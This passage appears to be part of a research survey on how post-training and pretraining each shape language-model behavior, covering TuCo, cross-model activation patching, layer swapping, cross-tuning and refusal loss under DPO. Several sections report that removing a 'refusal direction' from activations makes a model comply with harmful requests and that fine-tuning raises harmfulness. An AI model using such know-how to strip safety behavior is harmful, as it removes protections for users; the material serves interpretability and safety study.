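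The top direction has to be scaled up because it is only a small part of the change. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found that it would have too little effect at its original strength. When they kept only the scaled-up top direction in a reasoning version of Qwen2.5 7B and dropped the others, a safety score fell from 77.4 to 73.2 and an instruction-following score from 78.2 to 74.6. Most other models also got worse on such tests, although a Llama model whose training had included SFT improved on safety and general knowledge. Ye and colleagues conclude that the smaller directions preserve abilities other than reasoning, but their test also amplified the top direction, which may have caused some of the losses.

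A change can also contain very little information and still have a large effect. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers (26 bytes), with fixed random matrices spreading their effect across the model's weights. This raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT with 13 numbers reached only 83%. Some of the gain may have come from adapting to the format, because the model scored 88% before this training in another of their comparisons. In that comparison, training 13 numbers still raised the average across six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, while training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 55%.

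Counting the weights that changed doesn't solve the problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025), Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and preference optimization left 69% to 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left 6% to 15%. Much of this apparent lack of change is due to rounding. The usual storage format, bfloat16, can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, so a weight of 0.5 appears unchanged until it has moved by about 0.002. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) shows that most updates in reinforcement learning are below this threshold. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted with a rule designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 19%.

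Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the changes had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, so almost every direction in each matrix had changed at least slightly. This doesn't contradict Cai and colleagues, because a direction adds to the rank however little it affects behavior.

Much of the detail in a weight difference has no measurable effect on common benchmarks. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) compressed the difference between Qwen3-14B and its base model to less than a sixth of the full model's size. Average accuracy on five tests was 71.7%, compared with 71.3% without compression. But these tests cover basic science and common sense, so they wouldn't show whether compression had removed a refusal or made the model flatter more.

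### TuCo's two components

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, compare the two models layer by layer on a single prompt. The researchers run the post-trained model as usual, but at every layer they also give its residual stream, xₗ, to the corresponding layer of the base model:

PTCₗ = f_base(xₗ)

FTCₗ = f_post(xₗ) − f_base(xₗ)

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + PTCₗ + FTCₗ

The base layer's output is the pretraining component (PTC), and the remainder is the fine-tuning component (FTC). They always add up to the post-trained layer's real output, so measuring them doesn't change the reply. The algorithm sums each component over all the layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts what comes next. It then compares the lengths of the two sums:

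TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖)

Length here means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If the summed pretraining component has a length of 8 and the summed fine-tuning component a length of 2, TuCo is 2 / (8 + 2) = 0.2. The calculation takes about as much compute as running a model twice.

As a check, Nuti and colleagues compared chats written for training assistants with excerpts from web pages. A randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time in eight of nine models, but only 63% of the time in the ninth, Zephyr Gemma 7B. TuCo is usually lower on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

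The researchers prove that if the accumulated fine-tuning component stays small relative to the pretraining component at every layer, the two models end with similar activations. But the proven limit on the difference between those activations grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a 40-layer model whose layers can each pass on a disturbance at full strength, one factor in the limit is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. TuCo also uses only the final totals, which can be small even if the fine-tuning component was large partway through.

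### What the pretraining component contains

Nuti and colleagues describe TuCo as roughly the fraction of the final activation attributable to fine-tuning. The base and fine-tuning parts add up exactly to the final activation, but this split doesn't separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training. The base layers receive activations that post-training has already changed, so their output can include things they would never have produced in the base model.

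One of the paper's own examples shows how this happens. A model has two layers and starts from zero, and h is some vector. In the base model, the first layer adds h and the second layer adds a copy of whatever it receives, which is another h, for a total of 2h. In the post-trained model, the first layer adds 2h and the second adds nothing, so the total is also 2h. TuCo splits the post-trained model's computation as follows:

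| Layer | Input | Pretraining component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | h | h |
| Second | 2h | 2h | −2h |
| Sum | | 3h | −h |

TuCo is 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.25. Nuti and colleagues use the example to show that TuCo can detect internal changes that leave the final activation the same. The example also shows that the pretraining component differs from what pretraining alone would have produced. The layers add 2h in the base model but 3h in the pretraining component. The extra h appears because a base layer copied something that post-training had added, so it is part of the interaction between pretraining and post-training.

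Running the post-trained layers on the base model's activations would give a different share. The first layer would add 2h instead of h, and the second would add nothing instead of h. The differences, h and −h, sum to zero, so the share due to fine-tuning would be zero. As with the earlier shares of flattery, the result depends on which model the researcher starts from.

Contributions from different layers can also cancel before the algorithm measures their length. Suppose that post-training adds a signal at layer 10 meaning "the user wants praise", the base layers that follow turn it into flattery, and post-training erases the signal at layer 30. The summed fine-tuning component would be zero, and so would TuCo. The method would assign all the flattery to pretraining, even though the model would not have flattered the user without post-training.

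A TuCo of 0.2 doesn't mean that 20% of a reply, or 20% of its flattery, came from post-training, because the ratio doesn't show what either component does to the reply. A fine-tuning component of length 2 gives the same TuCo of 0.2 whether it reinforces or opposes the pretraining component. Much of a long vector may also have little influence on the next token.

### What scaling establishes

Changing the strength of the fine-tuning component and watching the behavior is better evidence of cause than measuring its length. Nuti and colleagues multiply the component by α at every layer:

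xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + PTCₗ + α·FTCₗ

Setting α to 0 gives the base model and setting it to 1 gives the post-trained model. The experiments used values from 0.75 to 1.25 on 23 sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about beliefs and personality. In Llama 2 13B, raising α from 1 to 1.25 increased agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. When the best α was chosen on four fifths of the questions and tested on the rest, agreement rose by 15 percentage points. The same procedure raised agreement with four other religions by 0 to 7 points, so the model wasn't just becoming more religious in general.

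Since the prompts and both sets of weights stayed the same, the experiment shows that the strength of the fine-tuning component affects these answers. Nuti and colleagues infer that Christian beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data, but post-training could have strengthened an association from pretraining without using any examples about Christianity. Checking the data, or repeating the fine-tuning without such examples, would test their explanation. Adding a random vector of the same length as the extra 25%, as Ilharco and colleagues did with weights, would also help rule out a general effect of disturbing the model.

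The result near α = 1 also doesn't measure the full effect of post-training. Suppose a model flatters in 5% of replies at α = 0, 60% at α = 1 and 62% at α = 1.25. Post-training raised the rate by 55 points, but testing only the last two settings would show a two-point change. Scaling a weight difference with λ has the same limitation, although the two methods can follow different paths between the same two models.

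Neither kind of scaling separates post-training from its interaction with pretraining. When α changes, the base layers receive different activations and produce different outputs, which contribute to the effect on behavior. Isolating that contribution requires running each model's later layers on activations from both models.

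## Swapping activations between the base and the post-trained model

Suppose that when a user asks for feedback on an essay, a direction associated with praise is much stronger at layer 20 of the post-trained model than at layer 20 of its base model. That difference may not be enough to produce flattery. Post-training may also have changed layer 25 to turn the direction into compliments, and without that change the same activations would have no effect. Or the difference at layer 20 may come from a change that post-training made at layer 5. To test these possibilities, researchers move activations from one model into the other and check whether the behavior also transfers.

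This is cross-model activation patching. Ordinary activation patching uses one model and two inputs, whereas the cross-model version, as *Weight Patching* (2026) defines it, uses two models and one input. If z is the output of some component and x is the input, the patched run is

M_base(x | do(z ← z_post(x)))

The researcher runs the base model on input x but overwrites the activation z with its value from the post-trained model. If the behavior appears, that value is sufficient to produce it in the base model. Patching the base model's value of z into the post-trained model tests whether the post-trained model's own value is necessary for the behavior. Like subtracting activations, both tests work only on models with a common origin.

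### A circuit that fine-tuning strengthened

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why fine-tuning Llama 7B on arithmetic also made it better at tracking which object is in which box. The test lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and asks the model to complete a sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama 7B got 66% right, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%.

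In Llama 7B, the researchers found 72 attention heads that could do the task at full accuracy without the other heads. Some of them find where in the text the right object appears, others pass that position on, and a final group uses it to fetch the object. In the arithmetic models, the same 72 heads scored 72% and 73% on their own, almost nine tenths of those models' full accuracy. The researchers then patched the output of each group from the arithmetic models into Llama 7B. Patching in the output of the fetching heads alone raised Llama 7B to the accuracy of the fine-tuned models.

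Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had. Fine-tuning also extended it, since a separate search found circuits of 175 heads in the arithmetic models, which contained nearly all of the original 72. The patching result shows only that Llama 7B can use the improved output of the fetching heads. The improvement itself may have happened in the earlier layers of the fine-tuned model, because the heads' output depends on them.

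### Directions that transfer and directions that don't

A researcher can also take a direction from one model and steer the other with it, instead of copying whole activations. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for truthfulness and refusal, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. Its truthfulness direction is the difference between a model's average activations on true and on false statements. Adding or subtracting this direction can make the model label a false statement as true, or the reverse. The base model's direction worked about as well in the instruct model as the instruct model's own. The two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04 on each of six sets of statements, on a scale where 1 is a complete reversal.

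The results for refusal were very different. The table shows how often the instruct model refused after the researchers removed a direction from its activations or added one to them.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Its own refusal direction | 1% | 100% |
| Direction from an SFT model with the same base | 36% | 98% |
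| Direction from the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect. It may have been too short to matter when added, but removing it, which doesn't depend on its length, also failed. The mismatch could partly come from differences in the prompt format and in the token position from which the researchers took the direction. However, adding the base model's direction to the SFT model made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

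In the refusal study, the chat model's direction also worked in the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer, from the base model to the chat model, including in the same two pairs. Despite the apparent conflict, both results can be true if the base model's later layers turn either direction into a refusal and the chat model's later layers respond mostly to the chat model's own direction. The two models would then share the mechanism that produces a refusal, even though harmful requests activate it differently after post-training. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The base model's direction also partly transferred in Qwen, where removing it cut the chat model's refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%. In Gemma, removing it only reduced them from 98% to 87%.

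The refusal direction changes under more than one company's post-training recipe. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse harmful requests using SFT, SFT with written-out reasoning, and preference optimization. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two methods.

A direction can also be present in both models but affect behavior in only one. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons a line of thought and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They gave Llama 3.1 8B and a reasoning model built on it the same reasoning text. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average activation shortly before a backtrack.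 The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding either one made the reasoning model backtrack more, but neither made the base model backtrack at all.

The two models have similar representations at layer 10, where these directions worked best, but their later layers use those representations differently. A researcher who looked only at layer 10 might conclude that backtracking already existed in the base model. Ward and colleagues tested only one reasoning model. Random noise also made it write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the backtracking direction did. The direction is also active in many places where the model doesn't backtrack, so it is probably only part of the mechanism.

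### Where in the prompt the change acts

As a model processes text, its attention layers store a key vector and a value vector for each token. They use this store, called the KV cache, to pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) had one model write a reply using the cache that another had computed for the same prompt. They fine-tuned three models on 12 narrow tasks. The original models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiments cover a small amount of extra training, not all of post-training.

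Giving the original model the fine-tuned model's cache was usually enough to transfer habits such as always answering in German, and the reverse swap mostly removed them. Harmful dispositions transferred too, though less completely. A Qwen2.5 model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned replies 7.2% of the time, while the original never did. With the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and reply, the original gave them 4.8% of the time. Skills such as extracting records into a data format mostly failed to transfer, so they depend on the new weights while the model is writing.

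Llama's habit of reasoning step by step even when told not to shows why both directions matter. The fine-tuned cache could produce the habit in the original model, but the fine-tuned model kept the habit without that cache. A researcher who ran only the first test might have concluded that the habit depends on how the model processes the prompt, when the new weights could also produce it without the cache. Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning often works like steering that the model applies to its own prompt, especially at the chat template's tokens, and that it activates behavior the original model could already express. But the fine-tuned models relied less on their caches after training with higher learning rates or with all weights free to change, so full post-training may depend less on such steering.

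In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock found a similar pattern between true base models and their SFT versions. The models judged whether a text was written by a person or an AI, and Laubrock scored how well they told the two apart, with 0 for chance and negative scores for getting them backwards. On textbook summaries, Apertus 1.5 8B scored 0.43 as a base model and −0.04 after SFT. Giving the SFT model the base model's layer-16 activations for the summary made almost no difference, but giving it the activations for the question after the summary raised the score to 0.41. So by the middle of the network, SFT had changed how the model used the text to answer the question more than it had changed how the model represented the text.

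The weights that caused the drop were in the early layers. Replacing the first 8 of the base model's 32 layers with the SFT model's was enough to eliminate the base model's ability to tell the texts apart. Because the models diverged at the answer position, late in the prompt and deep in the network, the final layers could easily have been blamed instead.

### Crossing early and late layers

In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Yifan Zhou uses the same kind of swap to measure how much a change in the late layers depends on changes in the early ones. Both models start from the same raw prompt and always choose their most likely next token, until their choices differ. At that point, Zhou runs all four combinations of the two models' early and late layers. In the Llama models, the late layers begin at layer 19 of 32.

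Let m(early, late) be the logit of the post-trained model's token minus the logit of the base model's token, where "early" and "late" show which model each set of layers comes from. There are two ways to measure the effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the post-trained ones:

Δ_base = m(base, post) − m(base, base)

Δ_post = m(post, post) − m(post, base)

C = Δ_post − Δ_base

Δ_base is the effect when the late layers receive the base model's activations, and Δ_post is the effect when they receive the post-trained model's. C is the interaction between the early and late changes. Here is an invented example:

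| Margin in logits | Base late layers | Post-trained late layers | Effect of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | −2 | −1 | Δ_base = 1 |
| Post-trained early layers | 0 | 3 | Δ_post = 3 |

C is 3 − 1 = 2. The total change, from −2 to 3, is 5 logits. Changing only the early layers adds 2 logits, changing only the late layers adds 1, and the remaining 2 appear only when both change. A researcher who patched the late layers only in the post-trained model would measure an effect of 3 logits and might attribute all of it to those layers.

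C can also be negative, for example when the two changes are partly redundant. If the early and late changes each raised the margin by 4 on their own but by only 5 together, then Δ_post would be 1 and C would be −3.

Zhou's results include one clear case where a late change works without the early one. It occurs in OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics.

| Effect of the post-trained late layers | On base activations | On their own model's activations | C |
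|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five base and instruct pairs | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers make its preferred token about 31 times as likely relative to the base model's token (e^3.43), even when they receive activations from a model without the mathematics training. The effect is almost the same on OpenMath2's own activations, and the uncertainty range for C includes zero.

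The five instruct models have 4 to 32 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Their late layers have less than a third of their normal effect when they receive activations from the base model. These layers make the instruct model's token the top choice in 22% of cases with base activations and 51% with the instruct model's own activations. C was positive in every base-instruct pair, from 1.25 for Llama 3.1 8B to 2.53 for Mistral 7B.

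A single token choice can affect the rest of an answer. On GSM8K problems, Zhou forced Llama's instruct model to use either its own preferred token or the base model's at the first meaningful disagreement between the two models, then let it finish. It answered 74.9% of the problems correctly with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's.

C varies among models post-trained from the same base model. Zhou compared seven models derived from Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,400 prompts, which covered facts, reasoning, formatting, conversation and safety. C ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tülu 3 model, with Meta's instruct model at 1.57. OpenMath2's near-zero result on mathematics prompts doesn't extend to this broader set, where its late layers worked somewhat better on base activations than on its own.

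### Identical answers, different instructions

The seven models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show why C varies. Zhou therefore fine-tuned the same base model twice on identical responses. Each response answered a short problem in one of four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed characters. The prompts in one fine-tune asked for the format in ordinary words, while those in the other used an arbitrary code, such as "::DAX::", that meant nothing to the base model. The problems, number of examples and training settings were also the same. Zhou repeated the experiment with three random seeds on each of two base models.

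| C, range over three seeds | Ordinary instructions | Codes | Average increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 to 1.58 | 3.88 to 9.87 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.22 to −3.82 | −2.50 to 2.91 | 4.18 |

All the fine-tuned models used the requested format at least 99.8% of the time, so this measure barely separates the two kinds of training. But the codes raised C in all six comparisons. Zhou tentatively suggests that the base model can already process a request for JSON, so a change in the late layers can work with its activations. In this explanation, the early layers must first learn to interpret a new code, and the late change depends on that learning.

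The increase in C is more reliable than its absolute level, which was still negative with the codes in two of the three Llama runs. For Qwen, the size of the increase also depends on the comparison token. Zhou measured the logit of the correct first token against that of the base model's most likely wrong token. Using only the correct token's logit lowered Qwen's average increase from 5.56 to 2.15, with a 95% interval that barely excluded zero. Llama's average hardly changed (4.13 against 4.18). The experiment is good evidence that the way a prompt requests a behavior can change how a model divides the work between layers. It covers only a simple formatting task, so it doesn't show that post-training on new skills generally raises C.

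### Ruling out simpler explanations

Further training on any data might make a model's early and late layers depend more on each other. To test this, Zhou continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on code in one run and on biomedical text in another, without any instruction data. Each model's loss on new text from its subject fell by almost 5%, so both had learned something. On the 1,400 general prompts, C was −0.002 for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model.

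These neutral controls show that further training doesn't automatically produce a large C. But they used much less training than a commercial post-training run, so the amount of training may still affect C. The subject of the test prompts also matters, since C for the biomedical model rose to 0.28 on biomedical prompts, though C for the code model stayed near zero (0.03) on code prompts.

A large C could also be an artifact of mismatched coordinates. If post-training had rotated the activations and adjusted the late layers to match, the new late layers would work badly on base activations even if both models represented the same information. Zhou estimated the rotation that best aligned each pair of models on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average C for the five instruct pairs was 1.61 before alignment and 1.62 after, so a simple rotation doesn't explain the large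 C.

C was positive in all five pairs wherever Zhou placed the boundary between early and late layers, from 40% of the way through the network to just before the last layer. The average peaked at 1.80 with the boundary halfway through and fell to 0.34 at the last layer, where little late computation was left to swap. Using the base model's final output step instead of the instruct model's gave 1.70, almost the same as the original 1.68.

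### Limits of the hybrids

Two of the four combinations are hybrids that never occur in normal use. Their late layers receive activations that they didn't encounter in training, which can produce behavior that neither model has. In Laubrock's Apertus experiment, the hybrid with 8 SFT layers at the bottom scored −0.50, well below both the base model (0.43) and the SFT model (−0.04). With only the first layer from the SFT model, the hybrid scored 0.73, better than either. When Laubrock repeated the swap with factual questions, where SFT had made little difference, the hybrids stayed close to the original models, so swapping layers doesn't disrupt every judgment. But the models were much better at the factual questions than at identifying AI text, and a small disturbance can more easily reorder answers that are close to chance.

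C also comes from an unusual set of tokens. Zhou measures it where the models first disagree, but they may agree on most tokens in a reply. At randomly chosen later disagreements, C was 56% as large. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at an earlier position, before the models disagreed, C was 3% as large. C therefore describes a kind of decision point and can't be used as the average effect of post-training on a whole reply. For a trait such as flattery, a researcher would have to choose the positions where the reply turns toward praise or criticism and measure C there.

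The rise in C across Tülu 3's checkpoints, from 0.46 after SFT to 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final model, does not show that DPO contributed most. Zhou compared each checkpoint with the base model at that checkpoint's own first disagreement, so the three figures can refer to different tokens. Studying DPO would require swapping layers between the SFT and DPO checkpoints and scoring the same tokens in all four combinations. Even then, C would measure how much the effect of DPO's changes to the late layers depends on its changes to the early layers, not how much of the behavior DPO caused.

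C is also not the interaction between pretraining and post-training. OpenMath2's late layers work on the base model's activations, but both models share the same pretraining. A C of zero therefore doesn't mean that the same mathematics training would have worked equally well on a different base model.

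## Varying pretraining as well as post-training

A researcher has to apply a recipe to a different base model to find out whether it would have had the same effect there. The smallest experiment that can reveal an interaction between base model and recipe is to apply two post-training recipes to each of two base models and compare the four results. One of the "recipes" can be no post-training, as in the flattery example with base models A and B, but using two real recipes avoids the problem of prompting raw base models.

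### Reading the four cells

Itzhak and colleagues call their version of this experiment cross-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B from the Allen Institute and Google's older T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Flan and Tülu 2, which consists of conversations with an assistant. They used three random seeds per combination, which made 12 models. Developers had originally fine-tuned OLMo on Tülu 2 and T5 on Flan.

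They then tested each model for 32 cognitive biases by comparing its answers to two versions of a prompt, one neutral and one with added material that biases people. In the test for anchoring, for example, the model decides how much of a resource to allocate, and the second version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means the added material made no difference, and a positive score means it moved the model's answer in the direction it usually moves people's.

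The table shows the results for belief bias on logically valid arguments. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The results for the three individual seeds are in brackets.

| Belief bias, valid arguments | Tülu 2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | −0.20 (−0.14, −0.26, −0.20) | −0.23 (−0.31, −0.31, −0.06) |
| T5 11B | 0.08 (0.09, 0.10, 0.06) | 0.10 (0.09, 0.11, 0.11) |

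The main effect of the base model is the T5 average minus the OLMo average, which is about 0.3. The main effect of the dataset is the Flan average minus the Tülu 2 average, which is almost zero. The interaction is the dataset's effect on T5 minus its effect on OLMo. Replacing Tülu 2 with Flan raised T5's score by 0.02 and lowered OLMo's by 0.03, so the interaction is 0.05.

We need the variation between seeds to judge whether these numbers could be due to chance. If scores within a cell have a standard deviation of s and each cell has n seeds, the standard error is s/√n for a main effect and 2s/√n for the interaction. The main effect of the base model is about seven times its standard error, while the interaction is only about half its standard error. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the main effect would take four times as many runs, or 12 seeds per cell instead of three.

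Results from a single seed can be misleading. On in-group bias, the tendency to favor one's own group, T5 trained on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 on the three seeds. On average, replacing Tülu 2 with Flan raised OLMo's score by 0.17 and lowered T5's by 0.30. The resulting interaction is large, at 0.47, but its standard error is about 0.30. The estimate would have been 0.78 with only the first seed in each cell and 0.23 with only the second.

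### Seeds for post-training and seeds for pretraining

Repeating only the post-training, as Itzhak and colleagues did, measures random variation with less compute than repeating the pretraining as well. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models more harmful in every case, so one run would have been enough to show the direction of the effect. But if a single run on each of two base models gave 0.73 and 0.82, the difference could easily be due to the seeds.

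Pretraining also varies randomly, and repeating only the fine-tuning doesn't measure that variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took existing 1-billion-parameter base models pretrained on 25 different datasets, with three seeds for each dataset. They gave every base model the same safety training in two separate runs, which produced 150 models, and measured how often each one failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These estimates are very uncertain (12% to 70% for the dataset), but two models pretrained on identical data can clearly differ considerably.

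The pretraining run mattered even more for which requests a model failed to refuse. Patterns of failed refusals had a correlation of 0.98 between two models from the same base, 0.81 between models from two pretraining runs on the same data, and 0.78 when the data differed as well. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their hardware, the result was barely more similar to the original than a run with a different seed.

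A study with one base model per dataset can't separate the effect of the pretraining data from the effect of the particular pretraining run. The same is true of cross-tuning. Fine-tuning with three seeds can show that OLMo and T5 respond differently, but not that another model pretrained on OLMo's data would respond as OLMo did.

### What cross-tuning found

To compare the models on all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a vector and grouped the vectors in two ways, by base model and by instruction dataset. They rated each grouping with the silhouette score, which is higher, up to 1, when models are closer to their own group than to the other.

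| Silhouette score | By base model | By instruction data | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per bias | 0.104 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| One score per test scenario | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.006 |

Grouping by base model worked better at both levels of detail. A clustering algorithm given no labels also separated the models by base model, with two exceptions. But 0.104 is a low score in absolute terms. Models with the same base were on average only about 11% closer to each other than models with different bases. Instruction data also had a statistically significant effect when the researchers used the scores for individual scenarios. The results suggest that the base model matters more than these two datasets do, but they don't show that instruction data hardly matters.

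The base models also differ in more than their pretraining data. T5 has 11 billion parameters to OLMo's 7 billion, and it uses an older architecture, with one network to process the prompt and another to generate the reply. Any of these differences could have shaped the biases. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this by testing six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, whose architectures are much more alike. Grouping by base model again worked better (0.096 against 0.014). However, six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so a test that shuffles the labels can't reach the usual 5% significance level.

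The main experiment used low-rank tuning, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This may have limited how far fine-tuning could change the model, making the base model look more important. The low-rank models also did not always match the developers' own versions. On the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, OLMo's three low-rank runs on Tülu 2 averaged −0.55, while the fully fine-tuned original scored −0.01. Across all the biases, the correlation between the original models' scores and the low-rank averages was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The fully fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models are therefore an important check, although there are few of them.

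### When the base model scores near zero

The base models' own scores would have given little warning of these differences. Here are the scores for belief bias on valid arguments before and after the developers' original fine-tuning:

| Belief bias, valid arguments | Base model | Original fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (Tülu 2) | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| T5 (Flan) | −0.03 | 0.50 | +0.53 |

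Neither base score is significantly different from zero. In cross-tuning, OLMo's average was negative and T5's was positive with either dataset, so the direction of the bias depended on the base model, even though the base models had almost the same score. From this table alone, a researcher would probably conclude that fine-tuning created both biases and, incorrectly, that Tülu 2 pushes models one way and Flan the other.

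Subtracting the base model's score in a before-and-after comparison doesn't remove the base model's influence on how training changes the score. T5 scored 0.07 lower than OLMo before low-rank tuning on Tülu 2 and 0.28 higher after it, so the change was 0.35 larger in T5. This difference is an interaction between the base model and the training, and each model's before-and-after comparison includes its part of the interaction in the measured effect of post-training.

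A score near zero can also mean that the base model couldn't do the test. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the OLMo base model scored 28.6% and the T5 base model 23.0%. A model that answers almost at random will give similar answers to the neutral and the biasing prompt, whatever tendencies it has.

Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning then makes visible. On their project page, they go further and say that fine-tuning surfaces the biases and does not introduce them. Cross-tuning can't establish that, because its results would look the same if neither base model had such a bias but the two learned different things from the same examples. Deciding between these explanations would require evidence from inside the base models.

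### Changing the last 500 million tokens

A cleaner way to vary pretraining is to start from one partly trained model and change only the text it trains on next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained six copies of an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint, taken after 49 billion tokens, for another 500 million tokens each. Each copy trained on a different kind of text: general web pages, web pages selected with another filter, writing about norms and AI behavior, safety text, mathematics, or synthetic educational material. The safety text contained descriptions of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those answers. All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on preference data that mostly rewards helpfulness.

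After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. DPO then reduced refusals in both, but by different amounts. The table shows results averaged over three sets of harmful requests and three seeds.

| Last 500 million tokens | Refusal after SFT | Points lost during DPO | Refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5% | 32.2 | 57.3% |
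| Safety text | 88.2% | 24.0 | 64.2% |

The 8.2-point difference in loss is the interaction. It doesn't depend on the choice of scale, since the web copy also lost more in log-odds (1.85 against 1.43). Lu and colleagues counted refusals using a list of phrases and checked the counts against a trained classifier, which agreed on at least 97% of replies.

Extra training alone can't explain the result, because both copies trained for the same number of extra tokens. Learning refusal phrases alone can't explain it either, because the text about norms contained more of them but gave no consistent protection. The filtered web text and the mathematics didn't help, but the educational text helped on some tests. The safety copy's weights moved about as far during DPO as the web copy's, so it didn't keep its refusals by learning less.

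The order of the training text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on both the filtered web text and the safety text, in opposite orders. During DPO, refusal fell by an average of 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text second, and by 36 in the copy trained on it first. Both copies had trained on the same documents, so even a complete list of a base model's training data may not be enough to predict how it will respond to post-training.

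The difference also appeared with reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues trained the web and safety copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1. In a second model family, Pythia 1B, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5 in the safety copy. That comparison is weaker because the safety copy started about 5 points lower, although it finished 10 points higher.

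The effect faded when the final 500 million tokens were a smaller share of all the training so far:

| Tokens before the final window | Window as a share of them | Reduction in refusal loss from safety text |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | about 0.5 points |

These figures include test prompts that overlap with the safety text, so the first is slightly higher than 8.2. The middle result is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. To check that the share matters and not just the age of the checkpoint, the researchers shortened the window at 49 billion tokens. The effect was still clear with 50 million tokens but almost disappeared with 5 million.

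For comparison, Olmo 3's midtraining is about 1.7% as long as the pretraining before it. That is long enough for its contents to matter in the same way, but midtraining mixes many kinds of text, so each kind amounts to much less than 1.7% of the length of pretraining.

Some of the safety copy's extra refusals were of harmless requests, and it scored about a point lower on general ability. The two copies' outputs differed at most weakly on a harm classifier. Lu and colleagues also tested for sycophancy, but the ranking of the copies changed with the scoring method, so there is no evidence that the final window affects it. The three seeds covered SFT, DPO and evaluation but not the final window, so part of the difference between any two copies could come from random variation in that stage, although the Pythia result makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

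### Equal behavior, unequal response

Either of Lu and colleagues' two SFT checkpoints would be a valid control for measuring the effect of DPO. The checkpoints refuse at nearly the same rate, but DPO has an effect of 32 points on one and 24 on the other. Models that behave alike before training can therefore respond differently to it. Reinforcement learning has more extreme cases, where even random rewards improve some base models and not others.

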